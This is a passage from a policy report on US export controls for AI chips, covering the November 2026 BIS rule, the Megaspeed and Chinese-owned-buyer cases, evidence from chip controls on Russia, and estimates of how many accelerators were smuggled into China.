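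It is harder to explain why BIS did so little in the meantime. Commerce had suspicions in 2024, but Nvidia kept Megaspeed as a customer until June 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that the company was still not on the blacklist on 10 November 2026. Investigators sometimes hold off on listing a suspect to avoid revealing their interest, but Megaspeed knew of that interest once agents interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department may have had other reasons for wanting Commerce to wait.

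Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges or court filings against Megaspeed, and the criminal investigation was continuing.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its new rule on 16 November, during the row over Megaspeed, and it took effect three days later. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said Commerce was "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS did not ask for comments before issuing it, but companies can send them until 19 January 2027.

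One of the rule's two controls on data centres' chips is a licence requirement for five high-risk countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), which also covers transfers within them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor makes certain reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if its supplier reported the transaction, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply to BIS for one.

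The other control limits how much computing a data centre may provide to companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to such companies. The control applies to data centres anywhere abroad, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries themselves. American cloud companies have no general exemption from it.

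That limit equals about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, but only about 330 of the newer B200s. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the limit.

A data centre below the limit can still train a substantial model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 computes about as fast as the H200, so 760 H200s could do the same work in about five months. Training the largest current models that way would take far too long. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to share work and data as one site, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

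Renting out computing over the internet moves no goods, so BIS had to attach the control to something it already regulated, the in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. If a Thai data centre that has served only Thai banks starts renting 1,000 H200s to a company in Beijing, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the servers have not moved.

That reasoning is harder to apply to a data centre that was already serving Chinese customers, because its use of the chips has not changed. BIS has given such operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This mainly threatens their future supply of chips, which matters a great deal to companies that need to replace their hardware every few years.

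BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reported that the computing must be used exclusively for that purpose and is subject to reporting requirements. Exclusive use could be hard to check, because a company such as ByteDance both runs recommender systems and trains large language models, and an operator that doesn't inspect its customers' work may be unable to tell which is running.

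The control also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS clearer power over remote access itself. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bill also needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

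### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

The headquarters test has a similar gap. BIS says in its May 2026 guidance that the test applies to destinations outside the United States. A Chinese-owned company in California can therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and install them there without an export licence.

In late November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose whose parent is Yuxing InfoTech. According to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia lists RiCloud as a preferred partner, which gives RiCloud priority access to chips and technical support, and Nvidia counts RiCloud's purchases as American sales in its public filings.

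The other is Aivres, the company that supplied Indosat. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports that CBS found Aivres had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) adds that some of the chips CBS traced were later leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia, and that the US government has accused neither RiCloud nor Aivres of wrongdoing.

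The CBS report matters even without evidence of smuggling. Selling chips to either company inside the United States may be legal, and so may reselling them to an independent Indonesian buyer, at least before November 2026. A company such as Aivres would now need a licence to send the same servers to Indonesia, but the purchase in California would still not require one.

Whether that gap is serious depends on what the owners can do with the chips. American inspectors and courts can easily reach hardware in San Jose, so it is harder to hide than hardware in a rented warehouse abroad. But a Chinese parent company could use it remotely, and a complicit subsidiary could buy chips as a respected Nvidia partner and then export them under a false description. The published findings show that such a purchase is possible, but not that either company has illegally exported chips this way. EconoTimes'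 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that senators had already asked Commerce, in a letter on 12 November, to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to suppliers there. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The wider case involved servers worth about $390 million that went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Fraud law is much less useful if the supplier knew the truth.

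In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. Traders must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. EconoTimes reported that the trade ministry is also checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix later left Malaysia lawfully.

These permits give Malaysian officials their own reason to stop a shipment to China, which American inspectors can't do. They don't affect a data centre in Johor that keeps its chips and rents them to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia has invested heavily in attracting data centres and has little reason to turn away their Chinese customers on Washington's behalf. Singapore's ministries have responded to the November rule by discussing its scope with American officials and looking for ways to keep access open for legitimate businesses.

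### Objections to the new rule

The rule burdens honest buyers in order to stop smuggling by others. A hospital in Bangkok that wants two servers now needs an American licence for them, and its supplier may prefer customers who are easier to sell to. The exemption for American companies also gives their cloud businesses an advantage over local ones. The US government may welcome that, but it gives the five governments less reason to help enforce the rule. BIS had just published a rule for licensing data centres in other countries when President Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November by saying, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries".

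Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not publish evidence for its choice of each country. The public record supports the choice of the four Asian countries better than the choice of Brazil. Each of the four appears in at least one American or Taiwanese prosecution, while Brazil appears in none. BIS may have intelligence about Brazil, but outsiders can't tell.

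India and Vietnam are missing from the list, although C4ADS traced diverted shipments through both. Vietnam, however, was in one of the country groups for which BIS began requiring licences in November 2023. If some of the shipments through Vietnam came after that date, they suggest that a licence requirement alone doesn't stop a determined smuggler.

Moving a rental business outside the five countries is harder than moving a smuggling route, because the access limit applies in every country abroad and a new data centre needs land and a large power supply. Chinese customers are more likely to conceal themselves by renting through another company. For example, a Malaysian operator could rent its chips to a Singaporean firm that sublets them to a laboratory in Beijing. BIS covers indirect access, but only if the seller knows about it. Grunewald's problem, that sellers know less about customers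 further along the chain, therefore applies to rented computing time as well as to servers.

One important difference is that customers above the limit are large and have to keep paying. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 760 H200s would cost about $17 million a year. An operator can reasonably investigate a customer of that size, and a front company would need a steady source of money that investigators could trace. Nvidia's planned location software would not reveal such a customer, because the chips would be where they should be. Smaller rentals spread over unrelated data centres would be much harder to find.

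BIS may also struggle to process the applications. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export applications were already waiting. An executive order from 1995 allows the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and existing data centres have only 90 days to obtain their licences. An operator that spent two weeks preparing its application could therefore miss its deadline even if officials met theirs. BIS could avoid this by letting operators continue while it considers an application filed on time.

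## What happened when ordinary chips were barred from Russia

The largest test so far of controls on electronics sold through distributors involves chips much cheaper than Nvidia's. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other governments banned or restricted sales to Russia of electronics, machine tools and other goods that its arms factories need.

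The chips are mostly ordinary ones, such as the processors, memory and power regulators in cars, modems and washing machines. Many cost a few dollars or less, and manufacturers sell them by the million. Among the more advanced types are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure and which are used in both fire alarms and cruise missiles. Russia imported more than $390 million worth of FPGAs after the invasion, largely through foreign distributors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a New York Times analysis.

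Ukrainian investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones had identified about 2,800 foreign parts by January 2024. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) reported that 95 per cent of the parts came from companies based in countries that had joined the controls, including 72 per cent from American companies. Chinese companies accounted for 4 per cent.

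### How customs studies work

Teardowns show that chips get through but not how many, so researchers use customs records to estimate the amount. Customs agencies around the world classify goods with the Harmonised System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere. Researchers pick the relevant codes and add up the trade under them. The codes are broad, however. Code 8542.31, for example, covers processors and controllers, including both the controller in a kettle and a processor for a guidance system.

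The most detailed source is a set of shipment records, with one entry for each import declaration. An entry can give the goods' value, brand, seller and Russian buyer. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, but researchers and journalists obtained these records through unofficial channels. The records are much less complete after 2023.

The alternative is mirror data. China's exports to Russia should match Russia's imports from China, so researchers can estimate Russia's imports by adding up what every other country reports selling to it. Mirror data are easier to get, but they contain only monthly or yearly totals for each product code, with no brands or company names.

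Shipment records also let researchers distinguish between the possible meanings of "American chips in Russia". A chip designed by an American company may have been made in Malaysia, sold by a trader in Hong Kong and shipped from Shenzhen. Bilousova and colleagues, most of whom work at the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, separated these stages for "battlefield goods", the 45 product codes that Western governments then considered most important to Russia's weapons. The shares below are by value, for January to October 2023.

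| Stage | Countries that had joined the controls | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's headquarters | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Place of dispatch to Russia | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Hong Kong companies made another 30.9 per cent of the final sales. Western and allied companies were responsible for nearly half of the products, but Western customs officers looking for parcels addressed to Russia could have found less than a twentieth of the trade.

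Intel was the largest producer, with $351 million worth of goods. Dell and Super Micro were also in the top fifteen, with about $100 million and $91 million. Bilousova and colleagues caution that such trade isn't necessarily illegal, because the controls have many exemptions.

### The fall and recovery of 2022 and 2023

Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, made one of the first big counts, using Russian import records it bought from Export Genius, an Indian data company. It found 3,292 chip shipments worth at least $100,000 each between 24 February and 31 December 2022. Re: Russia (2023), a website that analyses Russian politics, reports that 2,358 of these shipments carried American brands and were worth more than $740 million in total. Of those, 1,774, worth $570 million, came from Hong Kong and mainland China, mostly through small traders. According to eeNews Europe's *Chinese firms breaking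 Russian embargo with US chips*, China's trade with Russia in American chips had grown tenfold since the war began.

That growth rate applies only to American brands. For chips of all brands, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites Russian customs data showing that imports from China were worth $200 million in 2021 and more than two and a half times as much a year later.

Bilousova and colleagues tracked Russia's imports of the wider category of battlefield goods for almost three years. Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of these goods a month from January 2021 to February 2022, before the controls. The average fell to $565 million from March to July 2022, then returned to $1.04 billion from August to December. Russian importers needed about five months to find new suppliers.

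Bilousova and colleagues' total for the first ten months of 2023, $8.77 billion, averages $877 million a month, 16 per cent below the pre-war level. They give a monthly average of $932 million for 2023, a fall of only 10 per cent, and others have often repeated that figure. It appears to be the average for the whole recovery, starting in August 2022.

The pre-war average is also a questionable baseline, because Russia was stockpiling in the last quarter of 2021, when it imported $1.59 billion worth a month. Without those three months, the average would be about $890 million, almost the same as in 2023. FREE Policy Briefs, summarising later research, puts imports for the whole of 2023 at $12.5 billion, 2 per cent below the pre-war level. November and December can't account for all of the extra $3.7 billion, so the later count probably used fuller records or a longer list of goods. On either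 count, the controls had done little to reduce the value of the trade by the end of their second year.

### Goods that never reached Kazakhstan

After the invasion, European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan grew suspiciously fast. The three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. European goods bound for them can also travel by road through Russia, and may never leave the country.

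Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, tested for both kinds of evasion with trade data from January 2017 to December 2023. To find goods that disappeared on the way, they compared the two countries' records of the same trade:

log (imports that Kazakhstan reports from Germany ÷ exports that Germany reports to Kazakhstan)

If the records agree, the result is zero. It is normally close to zero or slightly above, because import values include freight and insurance. If Germany reports $100 million in exports to Kazakhstan and Kazakhstan reports only $60 million in imports from Germany, the result is about −0.5.

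For the three countries combined, the measure stayed near zero from 2017 to 2021, dropped by more than 0.4 in 2022 and fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of those two years. The missing goods amounted to about half of the abnormal growth in exports from the EU and Britain to the three countries.

A gap like this could have an innocent cause, such as a change in how Kazakhstan keeps its records. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore used a method called triple differencing, which makes three comparisons at once. In simplified form, for exports:

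effect = (S − N) for the three countries − (S − N) for the rest of the world

S is the change in the logarithm of exports of sanctioned goods after the sanctions began, and N is the same change for goods not under sanctions. A general boom in Kazakhstan raises both S and N there, so it cancels out. A worldwide rise in the price of sanctioned goods raises S everywhere, so it also cancels out. The remaining growth, specific to sanctioned goods going to these three countries, was roughly 25 to 45 per cent. The new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

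The extra exports to the three countries, including goods that went missing, replaced only about 10 per cent of the direct trade that the EU and Britain had lost with Russia, though the share was much higher for hundreds of individual products. Exporters in countries such as China and Turkey supplied most of the replacement goods.

In February 2023 the EU banned shipments of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from transiting through Russia. The gap for those goods then narrowed somewhat compared with the gap for other goods. Rerouting was also less common for products whose buyers usually rely on banks to finance the trade, which suggests that banks were refusing to finance some rerouted trade.

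### What the records get wrong

Importers can lie about the product code. For instance, the EU restricts industrial X-ray machines but not dental ones, and the two codes differ only in their last digits. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for unusual growth in products whose codes share their first four digits with a sanctioned product, and found too little for this kind of mislabeling to matter much overall. But their test would miss false codes that differ in the first four digits. In the Houston case, Nvidia accelerators were allegedly labeled as "adapters", which would probably have come under a different four-digit heading.

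The brand in a shipment record may also be wrong, since it is whatever someone wrote on the form. Some chips sold as Texas Instruments parts are counterfeits, or used chips that a trader has removed from old equipment and relabelled. Nikkei's count relied on the brands listed in these records, so it may overstate how many genuine American chips reached Russia. Teardowns are a more reliable way to tell whether chips are genuine because investigators can examine them directly, but they cover only the weapons that Ukraine recovers.

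Old stock is another complication. A chip that a Hong Kong trader sold to Russia in 2023 may have left the factory in 2019, when nobody had reason to stop it. Controls on new sales can't recover those chips, and their presence in Russia is weak evidence of how carefully distributors check their customers today. But stockpiles can't explain all the chips. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, told a Senate subcommittee in February 2024 that a growing share of the American chips in downed Russian weapons had been made after the invasion.

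The most serious error comes from hidden trade. Russian customs recorded about 537,000 imported Intel and AMD processors in 2023 and only 37,000 in 2024, a fall of 93 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* notes that Russian companies dispute the figures, and TechSpot describes chips still arriving through unofficial channels. A researcher who relied only on the customs records would conclude that the controls had almost ended the trade.

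### What later data show

The Kyiv School's researchers switched to mirror data because the Russian records had become so patchy. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of priority goods had stayed below half their pre-invasion value for an extended period. China's share had risen from 25–30 per cent to about 75 per cent, and direct sales from the countries that imposed the controls had nearly ended.

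This seems to contradict the earlier finding that imports had almost recovered by 2023. The change of method probably explains much of the difference. Risinger and colleagues compared mirror data with shipment records and found that the mirror data missed a meaningful part of the trade, especially from China and Hong Kong. The United Arab Emirates, the source of about 5 per cent of the priority goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures.

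Exporters have had more reason to hide sales to Russia since 2022, so undercounting has probably grown. To take an extreme case, if they had reported all their sales before the war and half of them afterwards, mirror data would show a 50 per cent fall even if actual sales had not changed. Trade may really have fallen after 2023 as American pressure on foreign banks increased, but the recorded drop of more than half is more likely to overstate the fall in value than to understate it.

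Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the second edition of the same series, that Hong Kong took over the trade that countries with controls had lost in processors and another large group of chips. They suspect that many of these chips are still Western products sent by a different route. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*, cites C4ADS data showing that Hong Kong companies shipped $750 million worth of priority goods to Russia from August to December 2023, including high-end Nvidia chips.

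Risinger and Hilgenstock also found that Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers for Chinese priority goods in 2025, a premium of about 300 per cent. Russia was already paying more than those customers in 2021, so the controls can't explain all of the premium, but it doubled in 2023 as Russia came to depend on Chinese suppliers.

Compared with the world price, however, Russia's premium across all its suppliers was below 50 per cent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently. Both results can be right because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China charges its other customers $1 for a part, the world price is $3 and Russia pays China $4. Russia's premium is 300 per cent over the price China charges others and 33 per cent over the world price. Cheap goods from other suppliers lower the average further. The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers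 treat extreme prices and combine products as different as chips and lathes.

The controls may have reduced the number of parts reaching Russia by noticeably more than the 2023 import values suggest, because prices rose. If they rose by 30 per cent, a 16 per cent fall in value would mean a 35 per cent fall in quantity. Whether that hurt Russia's arms industry is less clear, since even at four times the normal price a $20 chip is a trivial part of the cost of a cruise missile.

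Machine tools are a larger expense, and Russia also paid a premium of close to 300 per cent for Chinese ones in 2025. Yet computer-controlled machine tools were the only category of priority goods whose imports grew after the controls began.

### New duties for sellers

Western governments could not examine every shipment. From January to October 2023, battlefield goods entered Russia in more than 800,000 recorded transactions, worth an average of about $11,000. So the governments told companies which goods to watch and what to ask of their customers.

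The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan maintain a common high-priority list, which now has 50 six-digit customs codes in six tiers. Tier 1 consists of the integrated circuits that Russia most needs for precision weapons and can't make itself. The other tiers cover other electronics, mechanical parts such as bearings, equipment for making and testing electronics, and machine tools. A distributor can use the list to see that an order for Tier 1 chips from a new company in Kyrgyzstan deserves extra scrutiny, even if the chips are too ordinary to require a licence for export there.

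The EU went further by requiring a "no re-export to Russia" clause in sales contracts. Since March 2024, Article 12g of its main sanctions regulation on Russia has applied this requirement to exporters selling priority items and some other sensitive goods to most countries. The clause must forbid the buyer to send the goods to Russia, or elsewhere for use in Russia, and give the seller adequate remedies if the buyer does so. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

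Since December 2024, EU companies that sell priority items have also had to assess and document the risk that their goods will end up in Russia, and take steps to reduce it. They must make sure that the foreign subsidiaries they control do the same. Under American law, by contrast, a seller generally has to investigate only after a red flag appears.

The clause gives an honest exporter a reason to ask questions and a legal ground for cutting off a customer. But a front company would sign it with no intention of complying, and it binds only the direct buyer. If a German manufacturer sells to a distributor in Turkey, the distributor promises not to supply Russia, but Article 12g doesn't itself require the distributor to get the same promise from its own customers.

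The clause's effect on trade is hard to isolate, partly because the United States had begun threatening foreign banks at about the same time. Executive Order 14114, from December 2023, allows Washington to punish banks that handle transactions for Russia's arms industry. That threat may have reduced Indian exports to Russia. Risinger and colleagues report that India's exports of one tier of priority electronics grew from at most about $10 million in a typical month of 2023 to $69 million in June 2024. In July the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks. Exports still reached $137 million in August, but fell to $7 million in September. India may also have had diplomatic reasons to restrain the trade, and some of it may have continued undetected, but no contract clause has been linked to a comparable drop. Anna Vlasyuk, a legal researcher at the Kyiv School, and her co-authors have proposed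 giving banks a formal role in monitoring such trade.

### What the Senate found at four chipmakers

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) shows in unusual detail how manufacturers supervise distributors. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff spent a year examining internal documents from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips are found in Russian weapons more often than those of most other companies.

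Intel and Texas Instruments did not routinely audit their distributors' export controls. AMD and Analog Devices did, but they did not audit every distributor each year. An AMD official told the staff that such audits were "not difficult", which weakens any argument that they are impractical.

In July 2023, someone sent Texas Instruments the names of chips allegedly on their way to Russia, along with photographs of the boxes. The chips had gone through a customer of Texas Instruments' largest distributor. Both companies blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor to find out how it had accepted the customer.

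Conflict Armament Research also asks manufacturers to trace where chips from recovered weapons were first sold. AMD took three or four months to answer and gave dates, distributors and intended end users where it had them. Intel took up to 14 months, and in one case replied by pointing to its public list of distributors. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests since August 2022 but had not shared any findings by July 2024.

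In early 2024 BIS gave the four chipmakers customs data and asked them to compare it with their own sales records. All four found risky companies among their customers or their distributors' customers and took steps to stop supplying them. AMD then ran a special report with commercial risk software and found 11 more such companies. Analog Devices stopped selling to brokers and resellers and set up a team to look for suspicious orders, which blocked $66 million in sales in fiscal 2023. Much of the information had been available earlier. After the Kyiv School published a study of the trade in June 2023, banks contacted it, but no chipmaker did.

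According to the subcommittee's export figures, the four companies shipped over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, and nearly 12 times as many to Armenia. These increases are hard to explain without Russia, but they started from very low numbers. The companies shipped far more chips to China and Hong Kong, and those shipments fell over the same years, even as Hong Kong became a main source of Russia's chips. That trade is so large that a small part of it can supply Russia without visibly changing the total.

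The staff called the companies' efforts "abjectly lacking", but mostly criticized them for falling short of good practice. BIS recommends that companies audit their export controls annually but doesn't require it. The staff wrote that some companies had done the minimum the law requires, so the problem lies partly in the law.

### Action against distributors

By August 2024 BIS had added more than 1,000 parties from over 35 countries to the Entity List for suspected links to Russia's military. Because small traders can reopen under new names, BIS has also begun to list addresses, and sellers need a licence to supply any company at a listed address. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that $4 billion worth of chips passed through a single office address in Hong Kong.

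Governments have acted much less often against large distributors, which have more to lose. Three cases that are often mentioned together involved penalties for different conduct, and none was a government penalty for supplying Russia.

Avnet Asia, the Singapore arm of one of the world's biggest component distributors, settled with the US government in early 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Avnet Asia* alleges 53 violations. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes two schemes. An employee helped two Singapore companies obtain American goods for users in Iran and China between 2007 and 2009, in 29 shipments worth about $347,000. Another 18 shipments, worth about $814,000, went to China between 2012 and 2015, some to a company on the Entity List.

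Avnet Asia agreed to pay about $3.2 million, part of which BIS suspended. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Criminal Conspiracy to Export US Power Amplifiers*, the company admitted criminal liability for former employees' actions, and prosecutors separately charged one of them, Cheng Bo. The penalty was nearly three times the value of the goods in the two schemes, but it came more than five years after the last shipment and was tiny for a group of Avnet's size. It concerned illegal shipments that the distributor's own staff had helped to make, so it did not establish that a distributor is responsible for what an apparently honest customer does later.

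BIS went further with Arrow Electronics, an American distributor with sales of $28 billion in 2024. On 8 October 2025 it added Arrow's subsidiary Arrow China Electronics Trading to the Entity List, along with several names used by other Arrow units in the region. Bloomberg's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025) reports that the government accused them of helping Iranian proxies buy American technology. The listing threatened to cut the subsidiaries off from American chips, which would have hurt them far more than a fine like Avnet's.

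Within two weeks Arrow said that BIS would remove its units from the Entity List, and Akin Gump's *New Updates for 13-Nov-2025* (2025) records that BIS did so on 10 November. Arrow maintained that it had followed the law throughout. It also told Freifeld that a Hong Kong company which BIS had listed under Arrow's name was not part of the group, although six of that company's listed aliases were. This suggests that BIS had confused some of the companies. But KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) attributes the removal partly to commitments to improve export compliance, so the listing may have got results even if it was partly mistaken. BIS has not published those commitments. The episode also shows why BIS might hesitate to list a big distributor that thousands of lawful customers depend on for deliveries.

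The third case is a set of private lawsuits that dozens of Ukrainians filed in Texas in December 2025 against AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics over five attacks between 2023 and 2025. Techzine's *Intel and AMD sued for chips in Russian missiles* reports that one attack involved Iranian drones and the others Russian missiles. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of "willful ignorance" about resale. In a passage of the complaint published in The Texas Lawbook, they allege that the companies had extensive warning and still failed to take reasonable measures, in breach of their duties of care. The chipmakers had previously said that they complied fully with sanctions.

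The Avnet settlement left open whether a seller has a duty to people harmed by its chips after several resales. In these suits, a court would have to decide that question, and the plaintiffs would have to connect particular chips or practices to particular attacks, which is hard when the parts cost a few dollars and have no individual sales history. Filing the suits has penalised nobody, but it has given distributors a possible legal cost to consider that doesn't depend on BIS.

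### Cheap parts and costly servers

Ordinary chips are much harder to control than accelerators in one way. A trader can pack a million dollars' worth of small chips into a few boxes and sell them to dozens of buyers, none of whom needs help to use them. The $8.77 billion that Russia spent on battlefield goods in ten months of 2023 would have bought only about 31,000 AI servers at Earthmade's price of $280,000 each. A government could keep a register of that many servers and inspect a sample, but it could not do the same for hundreds of millions of loose components.

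Servers also leave more evidence when they are in use. A buyer of microcontrollers needs only somewhere to store them, but a large order of servers needs engineers to install it and the power and cooling that BIS tells sellers to ask about, so few organisations can be the real customer.

Sellers have limited power to stop the use of diverted chips by withholding support after the sale. Large operators want warranties, repairs and software updates, and a smuggled server may come with none of them. But at the low replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a Chinese laboratory with 1,000 diverted accelerators and no access to spare parts could still have nearly all the accelerators working several years later.

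Russia destroys its chips when it fires its missiles, so it has to keep buying, and every new order is another chance to stop the supply. An AI accelerator that reaches China keeps working for years, so each failure of the controls does more harm. But a missile needs only a few dozen chips, while training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators at once. Controls that stop only half of the supply might barely affect missile production and still seriously hold back an AI laboratory.

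The price evidence is also more relevant to accelerators than to missile parts. At the 300 per cent premium that Russia paid on Chinese goods, a $280,000 server would cost over $1.1 million. That increase would matter to a buyer planning to install thousands, though a government that considers AI a strategic priority might pay it, much as Russia did for machine tools.

Some features of the Russian trade do recur with AI chips. Risinger and colleagues contrast the dummy servers used in AI chip cases with the more ordinary methods Russia needs to buy at scale, mainly willing traders in countries that don't apply the controls. But Tom's Hardware mentions Indian companies that bought AI chips from Malaysia and sent them on to Russia, so costly hardware can also be moved by ordinary routes. New routes also appeared within months of the controls on Russia, much faster than BIS investigates a case.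 If shipments fall in the first six months of a new AI chip rule, the drop may therefore be temporary and isn't enough to show that the rule works.

The chipmakers' experience in 2024 is probably the most relevant to AI chips. They found suspicious customers quickly once BIS gave them outside data to compare with their sales records, and accelerator sellers have far fewer orders to check. Customs data would have been less useful in cases like Hao Global's, where the sale was between two American companies. The nearest equivalent in such cases would be bank records, such as records of the payments from China that funded Hao Global's purchases.

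The politics of AI chip controls are different. China was the main alternative supplier to Russia and had little wish to help the West, which left a large gap in the controls that no distributor could close. With AI chips, China is the destination, and the intermediaries are often in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Those countries trade heavily with China but also want American chips for their own data centres, which gives Washington more leverage over them than it ever had over Hong Kong's traders. India had not joined the controls on Russia either, but its exports fell steeply after the warning to its banks.

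## Estimates of how many AI chips have reached China

Nobody knows how many restricted AI chips are in China. BIS keeps no register of them and has little ability to investigate there. Researchers have counted a few hundred chips mentioned in public documents, and have estimated several hundred thousand by modelling the whole trade from allegations and guesses about what went unnoticed.

### Chips in the public record

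The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 450 chips at $30,000 each. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an earlier investigation based on open sources, describes A100s going from a company in Mumbai to several companies in Malaysia in 2024. It also mentions a Chinese buyer, but the investigators could find little about it except an address in Chengdu.

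For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products, and the chips were often a small item in a large order. One state institute, for instance, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. That purchase doesn't prove recent smuggling, because the chips could be stock from before the controls.

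Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese military and government and found 374 companies involved in the trade. Many of the notices openly named Nvidia products. A notice shows what a buyer wanted but doesn't always show that the buyer received it.

Records like these miss most of the trade. The biggest users of AI chips in China are private companies, which don't have to publish their tenders. Many of them also keep Nvidia hardware off their own books for fear of American sanctions, according to industry sources cited in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). C4ADS counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly, so its total would exclude an order for "one AI server". Customs data are also incomplete because some smugglers label their shipments as tea or toys,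 according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

The documents therefore prove that restricted chips reach Chinese buyers, but they are very little help in estimating how many. Company-1, the Super Micro customer in the New York indictment, allegedly bought well over a hundred times as many chips as C4ADS found in both searches.

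### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) has the most detailed estimate. Its results are in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's 8-bit computing speed relative to that of an Nvidia H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an A100 as about 0.3, so the 400 A100s in the Tampa case equal 126 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

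The estimate combines two Monte Carlo simulations, one starting with chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other with chips on sale inside China. In each, a computer repeatedly picks a random value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the total.

For the diversion calculation, Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from indictments and news reports, amounting to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and other schemes have surely escaped notice. In its simplest form the adjustment is:

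smuggled chips = alleged chips × share truly delivered ÷ share detected

Epoch AI's central guesses are that reports are about 80 per cent accurate and that about 25 per cent of diverted computing capacity has come to light. That gives:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

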